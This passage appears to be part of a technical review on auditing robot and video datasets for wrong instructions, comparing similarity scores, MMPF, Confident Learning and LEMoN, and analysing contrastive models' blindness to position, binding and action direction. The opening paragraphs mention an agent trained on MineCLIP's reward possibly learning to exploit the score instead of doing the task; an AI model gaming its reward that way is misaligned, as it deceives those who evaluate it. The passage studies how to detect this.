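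Jiang and colleagues later trained two agents to dig holes, one with MineCLIP's score as its reward and one with CLIP4MC's, then used MineCLIP to score 100 episodes from each. The agent trained with MineCLIP's score had the higher average. Without human judgements of the episodes, we can't tell whether it dug better holes or only learned to get high scores from MineCLIP. Jiang and colleagues also couldn't calculate a success rate comparable to Fan and colleagues', who had not published their thresholds, so they plotted the rate for a range of thresholds.

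The problem can also affect datasets meant for imitation. Fan and colleagues' training method saves some of the agent's own episodes and trains the agent to copy them. It saves every success that the game confirms, as well as other episodes whose total reward is unusually high. For the animal tasks, the cut-off is two standard deviations above the average of the episodes already saved. All the reward in a failed episode comes from MineCLIP, so this rule favours failures that MineCLIP overrates. If an engineer stored those episodes with their instructions and then used MineCLIP to find bad labels, it would tend to miss these failures because its own scores had helped select them.

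Checking with a different model helps only if that model makes different mistakes. CLIP4MC is a poor choice for checking an agent trained on MineCLIP, because both models started from CLIP's weights and learned from the same collection of YouTube videos. The auditor should use the game's own record of what happened where there is one, as there is for milk and wool. Otherwise, a person needs to watch a random sample of episodes from the agent being checked and include high-scoring ones, since the failures will be among those if the agent has learned to exploit the score.

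## How well do the scores find wrong instructions in robot data?

Holk and colleagues gave 30% of the episodes in several robot datasets a wrong instruction, then measured how well a similarity score and three other detectors found those episodes. The game studies did not run this test. In simulation, the score detected instructions that named the wrong object almost perfectly, but it did much worse on tasks that shared the same objects. On both real-robot datasets, it performed clearly worse than a method that never compares video with text.

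### The episodes and the planted errors

The simulated episodes come from four groups of tasks, or suites, that Liu, Zhu and colleagues introduced in *LIBERO* (2023). They wanted to study separately how robots learn about places, objects and goals, so three of the suites vary one thing at a time:

- In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot always puts a bowl on a plate. There are two identical bowls, and only their positions distinguish them.
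- In LIBERO-Object, the robot picks up and places a different object in each task.
- In LIBERO-Goal, the objects and their positions stay the same, and only the goal changes.
- LIBERO-10 consists of longer tasks that mix all three kinds of knowledge.

Each suite has ten tasks, and people recorded 50 demonstrations of each task, using remote control to steer the arm. Swapping instructions within a suite produces a particular kind of error, such as a wrong object in LIBERO-Object or a wrong location in LIBERO-Spatial.

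Holk and colleagues also recorded two datasets on real robots. The Table dataset has 1,260 demonstrations in which the robot focuses on, drives to, picks up or places a paper or a mug. The Bottle-mug dataset has 2,980 demonstrations. In some, the robot moves a bottle from a shelf to a box, and in others it picks up a mug and sets it at the missing corner of a rectangle. The operator neglected the head camera in 10% of the Bottle-mug episodes, so its pictures may not show the action.

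The researchers planted three kinds of error:

- **Instance-dependent errors (LIBERO).** They looked for episodes whose video embeddings lay close to those of another task, and gave each one the instruction of its nearest neighbour from a different task.
- **Clustered errors (LIBERO).** To imitate an annotator who makes the same mistake repeatedly, they divided each task's episodes into five clusters of similar videos, chose one cluster, and changed a fixed share of its instructions to another task's.
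- **Uniform errors (real robots).** They replaced instructions at random.

### The similarity score they tested

The similarity detector, which Holk and colleagues call Retrieval, adapts DIAL, the method for choosing robot labels described earlier. A video model from NVIDIA, Cosmos-Embed1, provides an embedding $v_i$ for each recording and $t_i$ for its instruction. Ridge regression then aligns the two sets of embeddings. If it maps videos to texts, it finds the matrix $W$ that minimises

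$$\sum_i \lVert Wv_i-t_i\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert W\rVert^2.$$

The first term brings each converted video embedding closer to its instruction, and the second keeps the entries of $W$ small to limit overfitting. The detector scores the aligned embeddings as CLIP does and flags the least similar 30%.

The regression makes this more than a pretrained model's similarity score. Holk and colleagues do not say which pairs they used to fit $W$, but an auditor normally has only the dataset under audit, including its errors. The fit would then depend on the other episodes' instructions. If 70% of the recordings of a mug going into a sink have the right instruction, $W$ will map similar recordings, including the mislabelled ones, roughly towards that text.

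Similarity scores without any such adaptation may do worse. *Robota-Embed* (2026) tested how often different models ranked the right robot clip first among 8,000. CLIP did so 1.2% of the time and the video model InternVideo2 1.6%, compared with 47.3% for a model built for robot data. This suggests that general-purpose embeddings miss much of what distinguishes one robot clip from another. They could still be useful for checking labels, because finding one clip among 8,000 is far harder than telling ten instructions apart.

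### What the similarity score found

The table gives the similarity detector's results in percent, with mislabelled episodes as the positive class. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 50 and, at 30% noise, an AUPRC of about 30.

| Dataset | Errors | F1 | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | Instance-dependent | 98.9 | 97.1 | 94.0 |
| LIBERO-Object | Clustered | 97.4 | 98.0 | 90.0 |
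| LIBERO-10 | Instance-dependent | 89.0 | 88.2 | 77.9 |
| LIBERO-10 | Clustered | 91.4 | 99.5 | 97.2 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | Instance-dependent | 79.9 | 78.3 | 61.2 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | Clustered | 68.3 | 74.1 | 49.0 |
| LIBERO-Goal | Instance-dependent | 71.6 | 75.1 | 56.3 |
| LIBERO-Goal | Clustered | 68.5 | 78.7 | 61.8 |
| Table | Uniform | 79.9 | 87.8 | 76.1 |
| Bottle-mug | Uniform | 54.9 | 83.6 | 60.4 |

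The score worked best when the wrong instruction named a different object. In LIBERO-Goal, where every recording shows the same objects, it ranked a mislabelled episode as less suspect than a correct one about a quarter of the time, and LIBERO-Spatial was about as hard.

At 30% noise, 378 of the Table dataset's 1,260 instructions are wrong. If the detector flags 378 episodes, precision and recall are equal, so an F1 of 79.9 means that it finds about 302 errors, misses 76 and raises 76 false alarms. This would be a useful first pass for a human reviewer. But at 3% noise, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, about four in five flagged episodes would have correct instructions.

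### MMPF: comparing episodes with each other

Holk and colleagues' own method, Multimodal Probabilistic Fusion (MMPF), instead checks which instruction similar episodes have. It treats instructions as category names and never uses their wording.

MMPF makes a separate prediction from each data source. In LIBERO, these are the head camera, the wrist camera and the robot's record of its joints and actions. Cosmos-Embed1 supplies the video embeddings. For the robot's record, Holk and colleagues trained a small encoder on tasks that need no labels, such as filling in hidden parts of a movement and detecting whether a recording is played forwards or backwards.

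For each source $m$, MMPF first takes the 30 nearest neighbours of an episode and lets them vote with their stored instructions. A neighbour $j$ at distance $d_j$ has the weight $w_j=\exp(-d_j/\sigma)$, so closer ones count for more, and the vote for instruction $y$ is

$$p_m^{\text{near}}(y)=\frac{\sum_{j:\,\text{stored label is }y}w_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

It then measures how far the episode's embedding $z$ lies from each instruction's prototype $\mu_y$, the average embedding of all episodes stored with that instruction:

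$$p_m^{\text{proto}}(y)\propto\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z-\mu_y\rVert}{\tau_m}\right).$$

The prototypes guard against a neighbourhood that happens to be sparse or unrepresentative. MMPF combines the two distributions by multiplying their square roots and rescaling, so an instruction needs support from both to do well. (A tiny constant keeps an instruction with no votes from getting a probability of exactly zero.)

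Finally, MMPF merges the sources. A source that spreads its probability evenly over the $C$ possible instructions offers no guidance, so its weight depends on its entropy $H$, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

$$r_m=1-\frac{H(p_m)}{\log C},\qquad p(y)\propto\prod_m p_m(y)^{r_m}.$$

If the most probable instruction differs from the stored one, MMPF flags the episode and proposes the new instruction as a correction.

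Suppose an arm took a mug out of a sink, but the stored instruction is to put it in, and these are the only two instructions. The head camera gives "take out" 90%, the blocked wrist camera gives 50%, and the joint record gives 40%. Their weights are 0.53, 0 and 0.03, so the head camera dominates and "take out" ends up with 76%. (The three starting percentages are invented.)

MMPF's AUROC was at least 99.0 in all ten tests, and its F1 ranged from 88.9 to 100.

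#### When the vote fails

The vote works because most neighbours are correctly labelled. If 30% of labels are randomly wrong and all 30 of an episode's neighbours show the same task, about 21 will have the right instruction, and the other nine will be spread over several wrong ones. If an annotator gives every episode of a task the same wrong instruction, the neighbours will share the error and MMPF will accept it. A pretrained similarity score could still reveal the mistake, because it doesn't depend on the dataset's other labels. A score aligned by ridge regression on the same labels would lose some of that independence.

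MMPF also needs a fixed list of instructions with several episodes for each. BC-Z fits well because it repeats a short list of instructions, but a collection in which nearly every episode has its own wording does not. Holk and colleagues suggest pooling votes across instructions with similar text embeddings, but leave this to future work.

### Two older detectors

The comparison included two general methods for finding label errors. One was the method of Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, which needs a classifier that predicts a label from a recording:

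1. Train the classifier on part of the data and predict the rest, rotating the parts until every episode has a prediction from a model that did not train on it.
2. For each label, average the probability that the classifier gives it among episodes stored with that label. This average is the label's threshold.
3. If an episode's probability for some *other* label reaches that label's threshold, count the episode as a probable error. Where several labels qualify, take the most probable.

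For example, if episodes stored as "take out" get an average of 70% for "take out", an episode stored as "put in" with 75% for "take out" counts as an error. Each label has its own threshold because a classifier may generally be more confident about some labels than others. The counts also provide an estimate of the noise rate, which a similarity score alone cannot do.

Northcutt and colleagues assume that the chance of an error depends only on the true label. Under this assumption, a labeller may confuse leopards with jaguars more often than with bathtubs, but is equally likely to make either mistake on every picture of a leopard. Holk and colleagues' simulated errors break this assumption because they depend on the recording, while the uniform errors in the real-robot data fit it.

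The other detector, LEMoN, extends the similarity score. Zhang, Balagopalan and colleagues (2024), in *LEMoN*, define the suspicion of an image $x$ with caption $y$ as

$$s=d(x,y)+\beta\,s_n+\gamma\,s_m.$$

The first term is one minus the cosine between image and caption, so setting $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to zero gives plain similarity scoring. To compute $s_n$, the method finds the images most similar to $x$ and measures how far their captions are from $y$. To compute $s_m$, it finds the captions most similar to $y$ and measures how far their images are from $x$. Suppose a picture of a train has a caption about a plane. The nearest images will mostly have captions about trains, which makes $s_n$ large. Both terms give less weight to neighbours that are distant or look mislabelled themselves.

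### Why did the similarity score lose?

The four detectors' AUROCs on a selection of the tests show an uneven pattern. The LIBERO rows use instance-dependent errors.

| Dataset | Similarity | LEMoN | Confident Learning | MMPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | 97.1 | 97.9 | 99.4 | 99.8 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 78.3 | 83.1 | 74.6 | 99.8 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 75.1 | 78.3 | 77.7 | 99.2 |
| Table | 87.8 | 92.3 | 98.5 | 99.6 |
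| Bottle-mug | 83.6 | 83.9 | 99.6 | 99.9 |

MMPF used the robot's joint record as well as the cameras, while Holk and colleagues gave the other methods only video and instruction embeddings. On Bottle-mug, the joint record explains very little of MMPF's lead over the similarity score. MMPF had an F1 of 91.8 with the joint record and 90.7 with only the cameras, compared with 54.9 for the similarity score. Voting by neighbours mattered most, since it reached an F1 of 89.5 without prototypes, while prototypes without neighbours had a precision of only 33%.

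Confident Learning ranked the Bottle-mug errors almost perfectly using the same video embeddings as the similarity score, so those embeddings must contain enough information to tell the tasks apart. LEMoN also uses neighbours but compares their instructions through text embeddings, and it did hardly better than similarity alone. The weakness may therefore be in the text embeddings. "Pick up the bottle" and "place the bottle" probably have similar text embeddings, which would make them hard for the score to separate, whereas MMPF and Confident Learning treat them as two unrelated categories.

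This explanation doesn't settle the question for LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Goal, where Confident Learning did no better than the similarity score. The errors there break Confident Learning's main assumption, and the joint record may matter more on these tasks. An arm reaching for the left bowl moves differently from one reaching for the right bowl, even if the two videos have similar embeddings. Holk and colleagues tested MMPF without the joint record only on Bottle-mug, not on the simulated tasks.

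### Problems with the test

The simulated errors may exaggerate MMPF's lead. Holk and colleagues used Cosmos-Embed1 to place them, so each instance-dependent error pairs an episode with the instruction of a task that has similar video embeddings. These errors are hard to find for any detector that relies on the same embeddings, but MMPF can also use the joint record, which wasn't used to place them. The random errors on real robots don't have this problem, and MMPF led there too, though by less than on LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Goal.

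The noise rate raises two more doubts. The score-based detectors needed the true rate to set their thresholds, whereas MMPF does not. The actual rate in the clustered tests is also uncertain. Changing the labels in one of five equal clusters would produce at most 20% noise, so either the clusters were uneven or the rate was lower than 30%.

#### F1 scores that don't fit the rankings

Some of the reported F1 scores are incompatible with the AUROCs beside them. Suppose a detector flags as many episodes as there are errors, and misses a share $m$ of the errors. It must then raise as many false alarms as it misses errors, and each false alarm ranks above each missed error. With a noise rate $\pi$, counting these wrongly ordered pairs gives

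$$\text{AUROC}\le 1-\frac{m^2\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

On Bottle-mug, Confident Learning had an F1 of 66.8, so $m$ would be 0.332 and the AUROC could be at most 95.3, but the reported AUROC is 99.6. Holk and colleagues may have used Confident Learning's own decision rule to compute the F1, in which case the low F1 reflects a poor threshold rather than a poor ranking.

The similarity score has the opposite discrepancy on LIBERO-Object, where its reported AUROC of 97.1 is too low for its F1 of 98.9. An F1 of 98.9 at the matched threshold would mean that 98.9% of the mislabelled episodes rank above at least 99.5% of the correct ones, which guarantees an AUROC of at least 98.4. The two numbers probably come from different scores or decision rules, so the AUROCs are a safer basis for comparing methods, and the count of 302 errors found in the Table dataset is only approximate.

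MMPF can also flag episodes whose sensors give no clear evidence. On Bottle-mug, its precision of 99.9% and recall of 84.9% measure how well it finds both wrong instructions and neglected cameras. It caught 99.2% of the wrong instructions but only 30% of the episodes with neglected cameras, so its F1 of 91.8 understates how well it finds wrong instructions.

Holk and colleagues do not state whether the similarity score's F1 of 54.9 also counts the camera problems. If it does, even a perfect ranking of wrong instructions would have an F1 of about 90, because the detector would flag fewer episodes than there were errors. That is still far above 54.9, and the AUROC of 83.6 also suggests a weakness in the ranking itself.

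### Errors that nobody planted

Holk and colleagues leave naturally occurring label noise to future work. Planted errors can make a detector look much better than it is. Zhang and colleagues first tested CLIP similarity and LEMoN on image datasets in which about 40% of the labels were known to be wrong. They then ran both detectors on the original datasets and checked each detector's 200 most suspect images by hand, without knowing which detector had chosen which image.

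| Dataset | CLIP similarity: AUROC, known errors | CLIP similarity: truly wrong in top 200 | LEMoN: truly wrong in top 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30k captions | 94.8 | 32.5% | 41.0% |
| COCO captions | 93.8 | 19.5% | 25.5% |
| CIFAR-10 categories | 92.2 | 5.5% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-100 categories | 80.8 | 11.0% | 20.5% |

A method can therefore have an AUROC above 90 and still flag mostly correct labels. Much of the drop must come from the lower noise rate, since a dataset with few errors cannot fill the list with them. Natural errors may also be subtler than planted ones, and Zhang and colleagues found many of them ambiguous, for instance because the image was blurry. Recall is unknown because nobody checked the thousands of images outside the top 200.

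Zhang and colleagues also planted errors in a more specialised kind of data, chest X-ray reports. Plain similarity scores from a model pretrained on biomedical images and texts had an AUROC of only 64.1. LEMoN raised this to 70.4 with settings tuned on examples with known errors. On the caption datasets, 100 to 500 such examples were enough for tuning, a number that a robotics team could realistically check.

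Some robot datasets contain natural errors, but work on them has not measured how well similarity scores find those errors. *OpenGVL* (2025) used a vision-language model's estimates of task progress to examine public datasets from a hub that held more than 13,000. Common problems were poorly defined tasks, ambiguous labels, and failed or unusual examples, but the paper gives no noise rate. *I-FailSense* made its mismatches by replacing instructions with others from the same category, such as a different lifting or pushing task. These mismatches are harder to detect than random swaps, but they are still artificial.

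*FailBench* (2026), a test set for vision-language judges, comes closer. Part of it uses household recordings from BridgeData V2, a real-robot dataset, and includes 25 attempts in which the robot handled the wrong object, 25 in which an object ended up in the wrong state or place, and 50 successes. Scoring these recordings against their instructions would test a similarity score on real mistakes. However, the robot's operator made these mistakes, and annotators may make a different mix.

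### Does filtering improve the trained policy?

As described earlier, filtering with MMPF improved LIBERO policies on some suites but not on others. The table adds the results of filtering by similarity. Each figure is the average success rate of three policies, with a 95% confidence interval in brackets. In the last row, the scene is from LIBERO-Object but the instruction names a different object.

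| Test | No filtering | Similarity | MMPF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | 51.0% (42–60) | 50.5% (44–57) | 51.2% (40–62) |
| LIBERO-Goal | 58.7% (51–67) | 66.0% (60–73) | 77.5% (72–83) |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 70.3% (58–82) | 68.0% (58–78) | 76.7% (63–91) |
| LIBERO-Object | 86.2% (76–97) | 85.0% (68–100) | 83.2% (79–88) |
| Changed instruction | 15.0% (6–24) | 29.5% (24–35) | 30.9% (26–36) |

Filtering by similarity clearly helped only in the test with changed instructions, where it nearly doubled the success rate and did almost as well as MMPF. That result fits the high detection accuracy of similarity scores on LIBERO-Object. The gain on LIBERO-Goal is uncertain because the intervals overlap. Holk and colleagues also claim an improvement on LIBERO-Spatial, but their table shows a slight decline.

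After filtering with LEMoN, success on LIBERO-10 fell from 51.0% to 17.0%, although LEMoN's AUROC there was at least 93.6. Its F1 was much lower, at 74.6 and 63.5 for the two kinds of error. A badly placed threshold may have removed many good episodes, perhaps including most of those for some tasks, but Holk and colleagues don't report how many it removed.

Other experiments support their explanation that the gains were uneven because policies can often infer the task from the scene. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changed the target object in LIBERO-Object instructions, and in nearly all attempts the policy still carried out the original task. For example, when told to pick up tomato sauce, it went for the butter. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) replaced nouns in the instructions given to four policies. For at least two of them, success on the original task fell most on LIBERO-Goal. The scene gives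 no clue to the task in that suite, so a policy has to rely on the instruction, and correct instructions in training matter more.

On photo captions, LEMoN, a better detector than CLIP similarity, made little difference to the final model. Zhang and colleagues trained a captioning model on COCO with 40% noise and measured its quality with BLEU-4, which counts short word sequences shared with human captions. The model scored 35.0 without filtering, 37.8 after filtering by CLIP similarity, 38.0 after filtering by LEMoN, and 37.9 when trained on entirely clean data. Filtering by CLIP similarity therefore recovered nearly all of the quality lost to noise.

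### Deleting or relabelling

An episode with the wrong instruction may still be a good demonstration of something else, so an auditor can give it a new instruction instead of deleting it. Holk and colleagues compared both options on the Table dataset, with 80 trials for each policy. They tested only Confident Learning and MMPF, not the similarity score.

| Training data | Success, all tasks | Success, placing |
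|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 73.8% (63–82) | 50% |
| Suspects deleted, Confident Learning | 67.5% (57–77) | 60% |
| Suspects deleted, MMPF | 78.8% (69–86) | 40% |
| Suspects relabelled, Confident Learning | 85.0% (76–91) | 40% |
| Suspects relabelled, MMPF | 90.0% (82–95) | 65% |

Relabelling gave a higher overall success rate than deletion with both detectors. Holk and colleagues suggest that deletion hurts tasks such as placing, which require precise control and so need many demonstrations. But each placing figure rests on only 20 trials, and Confident Learning shows the opposite pattern. On Bottle-mug, relabelling with MMPF raised success from 62.5% (47–76) to 77.5% (63–88), while relabelling with Confident Learning gave 60.0%. The intervals reflect only the limited number of trials, and including differences between training runs would widen them.

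Relabelling also requires the detector to identify the correct instruction. The similarity score did this for 73.3% of the Table errors it caught, compared with 94.9% for MMPF. On Bottle-mug, the figures were 49.6% and 97.9%.

We can use these rates to estimate roughly how relabelling by similarity would affect the data. This assumes that the detector flags as many episodes as there are errors, that its F1 is calculated with wrong instructions as the positive class, and that every flagged episode gets a different instruction. Under these assumptions, false alarms turn correct labels into wrong ones.

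| | Table | Bottle-mug |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong instructions at the start | 378 of 1,260 (30%) | 894 of 2,980 (30%) |
| Wrong after deleting suspects | 76 of 882 (9%) | 403 of 2,086 (19%) |
| Wrong after relabelling suspects | 233 of 1,260 (18%) | 1,054 of 2,980 (35%) |

Relabelling by similarity would leave Bottle-mug with more wrong instructions than it started with. This estimate is too pessimistic if the detector keeps the stored instruction whenever that is also the best match, but it shows how quickly false alarms and bad corrections add up. Rewriting every instruction with a vision-language model, as Fang and colleagues did for MolmoAct2, avoids the need for a detector, but the model could replace any of the correct instructions with a wrong one.

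Zhang and colleagues warn that automatically deleting flagged examples could bias the remaining data, because detectors may flag correct but unusual examples, such as rare concepts or uncommon phrasing. In a robot dataset, these might be the only demonstrations of an unusual grasp or a rarely used tool. They recommend having an expert review the flagged examples instead.

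## Which wrong descriptions do the scores fail to notice?

In LIBERO, the similarity score found nearly all the instructions that named a wrong object, but it did much worse when the tasks used the same objects. Researchers have found similar weaknesses with photographs and videos of people by changing one detail at a time. Contrastive models are fairly good at recognising what a picture contains, but much worse at telling where things are, which way an action runs, or whether a sentence contains the word "not".

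Suppose a robot arm puts a red mug in a sink. The table lists ways the stored description could be wrong, roughly from easiest to hardest to detect, and the evidence that would have to change the embedding in each case.

| Error | Stored description | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | "Put the blue bowl in the sink" | The object in the gripper |
| Wrong colour | "Put the green mug in the sink" | The colour of that object |
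| Wrong position | "Put the red mug beside the sink" | Where the mug is relative to the sink |
| Reversed action | "Take the red mug out of the sink" | The order of the frames |
| Negation | "Do not put the red mug in the sink" | The word "not" |
| Wrong order of steps | "Turn on the tap, then put the red mug in the sink" | Which event came first |
| Near success | "Put the red mug in the sink", but the arm stops just above it | A small gap in the last few frames |

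### Why training rewards recognising objects

CLIP is trained to match each photo to its caption within a random batch. If the photo shows a red mug in a sink, most of the other captions will be about dogs, beaches or cars, so the model can reject them just by recognising a mug and a sink. To reject "a red mug beside a sink", the model would have to learn the difference between "in" and "beside", but that caption is unlikely to be in the same batch.

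By a rough calculation, ignoring word order adds little to a model's loss. Suppose a model gives "a mug in some grass" and "some grass in a mug" the same embedding but is otherwise perfect. When both captions are in the batch, each gets a probability of 50%, so the loss for an image that matches one of them is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If this happens to one image in 1,000, the average loss rises by about 0.0007.

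Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* by shuffling the words in the captions of two photo collections. Most models matched the photos with the shuffled captions almost as well as with the originals. Cutting the photos into pieces and rearranging the pieces also reduced performance only slightly. Models can therefore do well at the matching task used in contrastive training without using word order or the layout of the picture.

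The embeddings may still contain the information that the scores miss. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) argues that CLIP ignores structure when it compares a picture with a sentence, but that the picture embeddings and the sentence embeddings each retain it. That would fit Holk and colleagues' Bottle-mug results, where a classifier using the same video embeddings beat the similarity score.

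### Objects, colours and positions

The most detailed comparison of error types, *CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026), uses still pictures. It contains 1,776 pairs of synthetic but realistic pictures that differ in a single detail, with captions that differ in the same detail. A model passes a pair if both correct combinations of picture and caption score higher than both incorrect ones. Random scores would pass 16.7% of pairs, but none of the 22 contrastive models passed more than 13.9% overall.

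The table shows pass rates for some of the changes. NegCLIP is CLIP fine-tuned on deliberately difficult captions, and the last column gives the best result among 14 models.

| What changed | CLIP | NegCLIP | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of one object | 20.4% | 30.6% | 52.4% |
| Action | 7.9% | 13.2% | 48.8% |
| One object replaced | 5.9% | 7.3% | 29.7% |
| Colours of two objects swapped | 2.2% | 3.2% | 18.6% |
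| State of an object | 0.5% | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Object present or absent | 0.6% | 1.3% | 2.9% |
| Position of one object | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

A model that scores "the mug is left of the plate" higher for both pictures is right about one of them but still fails the pair, so a pass rate near zero does not mean that the model always scores the wrong caption higher. A label check is also an easier test, because it only compares captions for the same picture. But even when Delisle and Perona counted only those comparisons, the best model was right about both pictures in 24.5% of pairs, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

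Wrong objects can be hard to detect. These pictures contain about 21 recognisable objects on average, and replacing one leaves most of the scene unchanged. A cluttered kitchen counter may present the same difficulty. The scores detected wrong actions relatively well, perhaps because a still picture can show an action through posture. The action edits also changed more of the picture than most other edits did.

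A swap of two colours is much harder to detect than a change to one. If the description mentions a red mug and a blue bowl but the picture shows a blue mug and a red bowl, every word still matches something in the picture. To detect the error, the model has to link each colour to its object, which researchers call *binding*. For 21 of the 22 models, the pass rate on these swaps was at most 5.8%.

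#### Left and right

Position was the hardest detail in the table, and results on another set of photographs, What's Up, help explain why. Delisle and Perona used CLIP to choose between opposite captions for pictures of two objects. CLIP nearly always scored "left of" higher than "right of", so it chose correctly for 90.7% of the pictures with one object to the left of the other, but for only 11.2% of those with the object to the right.

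An auditor using this comparison would flag most correct "right of" labels and accept most "left of" labels, true or false. A separate threshold for each description would normally correct this bias, but it would not help here because, with the caption fixed at "left of", the correct picture outscored its opposite only 49.8% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

### Can harder training examples fix this?

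*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) made the problem widely known. Four experts put together 400 examples, each with two photographs and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "a mug in some grass" and "some grass in a mug". CLIP matched all four combinations correctly in 8.0% of examples, against 16.7% for guessing and 85.5% for people. When both photographs came from the same series, with similar people, backgrounds and lighting, CLIP got none right. Those examples are the closest to robot recordings, where the background hardly changes.

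*Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of Winoground's examples needed complex reasoning, so some of the test's difficulty has nothing to do with word order. But newer contrastive models score barely higher than older ones. The best that Delisle and Perona tried was a large version of Google's SigLIP 2, which reached 15.2%.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tried to fix the weakness with *hard negatives*, wrong examples that closely resemble the right one. To make NegCLIP, they fine-tuned CLIP on photographs with two additions to each batch:

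- For every caption, they added a false version with some words swapped, such as "the horse is drinking the grass".
- For every photograph, they added a similar one with its own captions, so that recognising the main objects would no longer be enough.

The ARO benchmark has more than 50,000 test cases. In two of its tests, the model must choose between a true caption and one with the objects or attributes swapped, so guessing is right 50% of the time. In the other two, it must pick the original caption from a set that includes four scrambled versions, so guessing is right 20% of the time.

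| Test | CLIP | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Relations between objects | 63% | 81% |
| Attributes of objects | 62% | 71% |
| Word order, COCO captions | 46% | 86% |
| Word order, Flickr30k captions | 59% | 91% |

#### Solving the test without the picture

These gains may overstate how much NegCLIP learned about pictures. One of ARO's false captions is "the grass is eating the horse", and another mentions an "open cat" and a "crouched door". Anyone could reject these without seeing the photograph. A model fine-tuned on swapped captions may likewise have learned which sentences sound odd.

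SugarCrepe, a later benchmark, therefore uses more fluent false captions. Even so, *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) warns that developers can imitate SugarCrepe's caption patterns in their training data. SugarCrepe++ makes this harder by adding a second true caption in different words and requiring both true captions to score higher than the false one. In Delisle and Perona's tests, CLoVe, another model trained with hard negatives, scored 84.9% on SugarCrepe against CLIP's 78.6%, but 56.1% on SugarCrepe++ against CLIP's 65.5%. It had apparently become more sensitive to wording in general, including differences that don't change the meaning. This would be a serious fault in a label check, because two annotators may describe the same action differently.

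Delisle and Perona conclude that hard negative captions don't help when the pictures change too. That is slightly too harsh, since NegCLIP, which was trained with such captions, passed 7.0% of their pairs, compared with 4.4% for the CLIP model it started from. But NegCLIP was still well below chance, and it did no better than that CLIP model on position. *Enhancing Compositional Reasoning in CLIP via Reconstruction and Alignment of Text Descriptions* (2025) also reports only a small gain from a more recent method, which raised the average score on CREPE, a test with altered captions, from 41.0 to 43.9.

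Training on detailed captions may be a better remedy. DreamLIP, which was trained on long machine-written descriptions of each picture, had the best results in the table for a changed colour and swapped colours, but its pass rate for changed positions was zero.

### An episode played backwards

Averaging the frame embeddings makes it impossible to tell an episode from its reverse. Let $v_1,\dots,v_T$ be the embeddings of the frames in their original order. Playing the episode backwards changes only the order of the sum:

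$$\bar v_{\text{reversed}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}v_{T+1-i}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}v_i=\bar v.$$

A recording and its reverse have the same average frame embedding, so they have the same similarity to every sentence. Suppose a recording shows an arm opening a drawer, and its reverse shows the drawer closing. "Open the drawer" gets the same score for both, and so does "close the drawer". Comparing the two descriptions doesn't help, because the same one scores higher for both recordings and is wrong for one of them. The same problem occurs with taking the highest frame score, or with any other rule that ignores frame order.

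A real recording of a drawer closing isn't an exact reversal of one of a drawer opening. For example, the arm may pause at the end, so the opening recording has more frames of an open drawer than the closing one. The average may then favour the right description, but only because of when the recording started and stopped.

Only some descriptions depend on the direction of the action. *Retro-Actions* (2019) divides actions into three groups: those that keep their name when reversed, those that turn into another action, and those whose reversal looks physically impossible. A reversed video of someone wiping a counter still shows wiping, but a reversed video of someone opening a jar shows them closing it. An auditor can quickly test a detector by scoring some drawer episodes forwards and backwards. If the scores are the same, the detector can't check the direction of the action.

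#### Do video models use the order?

A model that receives video frames in order can still fail to use their order. *Paxion* (2023) tested three video-language models on mismatches where the description gave the opposite action or the video was reversed. The models did little better than guessing on either, but much better when the description named the wrong object.

More recent results use *Chirality in Action* (2025), a dataset of videos of people performing opposite actions, such as opening and closing a door. In *Adapting MLLMs for Nuanced Video Retrieval*, Bagad and Zisserman (2025) used each action's name to search a set of videos that showed either that action or its opposite. The table gives the mean average precision on videos from three sources, including EPIC, which consists of kitchen recordings. Guessing would score about 50.

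| Model | Something-Something | EPIC | Charades |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, frames averaged | 52.0 | 51.0 | 48.4 |
| InternVideo 2 | 52.5 | 48.3 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding | 72.0 | 62.1 | 65.3 |
| Tarsier 2 | 77.7 | 67.4 | 60.5 |
| Tarsier 2, fine-tuned | 88.9 | 81.1 | 71.4 |

CLIP does as badly as the proof suggests, and InternVideo 2, a contrastive video model, does no better. The last three models are built on generative models, which seem to retain more about the order of events. An auditor can still compare their embeddings by cosine similarity.

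The fine-tuning in the last row used no videos. Bagad and Zisserman trained Tarsier 2 on 20,000 sets of three sentences. In each set, the first two sentences match and the third is a hard negative, which in some sets describes the opposite action. Hard negatives worked better here than for positions in photographs, perhaps because the videos' embeddings already contained the necessary information.

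#### Where the direction gets lost

In *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval*, Oyama, Lienhart and Satoh (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-Embedding on the benchmark from *Reversed in Time* (2024), which pairs video clips with their reversed copies and gives each version its own description. With only the 990 forward clips to choose from, the model ranked the right clip first for 89.5% of descriptions. Adding the reversed copies reduced this to 55.5%.

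The problem is mainly on the video side. A clip and its reverse had an average cosine of 0.95, and the difference between their embeddings had an average length of 0.29, compared with 0.67 for their descriptions. The two differences were also almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.089. If $v$ and $v'$ are the embeddings of a clip and its reverse, and $t$ and $t'$ those of their descriptions, the right description leads the opposite one by an average of

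$$\tfrac12\,(v-v')\cdot(t-t')\approx\tfrac12\times0.29\times0.67\times0.089\approx0.009.$$

This estimate is rough because it multiplies averages, but it shows how small the lead is. The model distinguishes the two sentences well enough, but little of the difference between them aligns with the difference between the videos.

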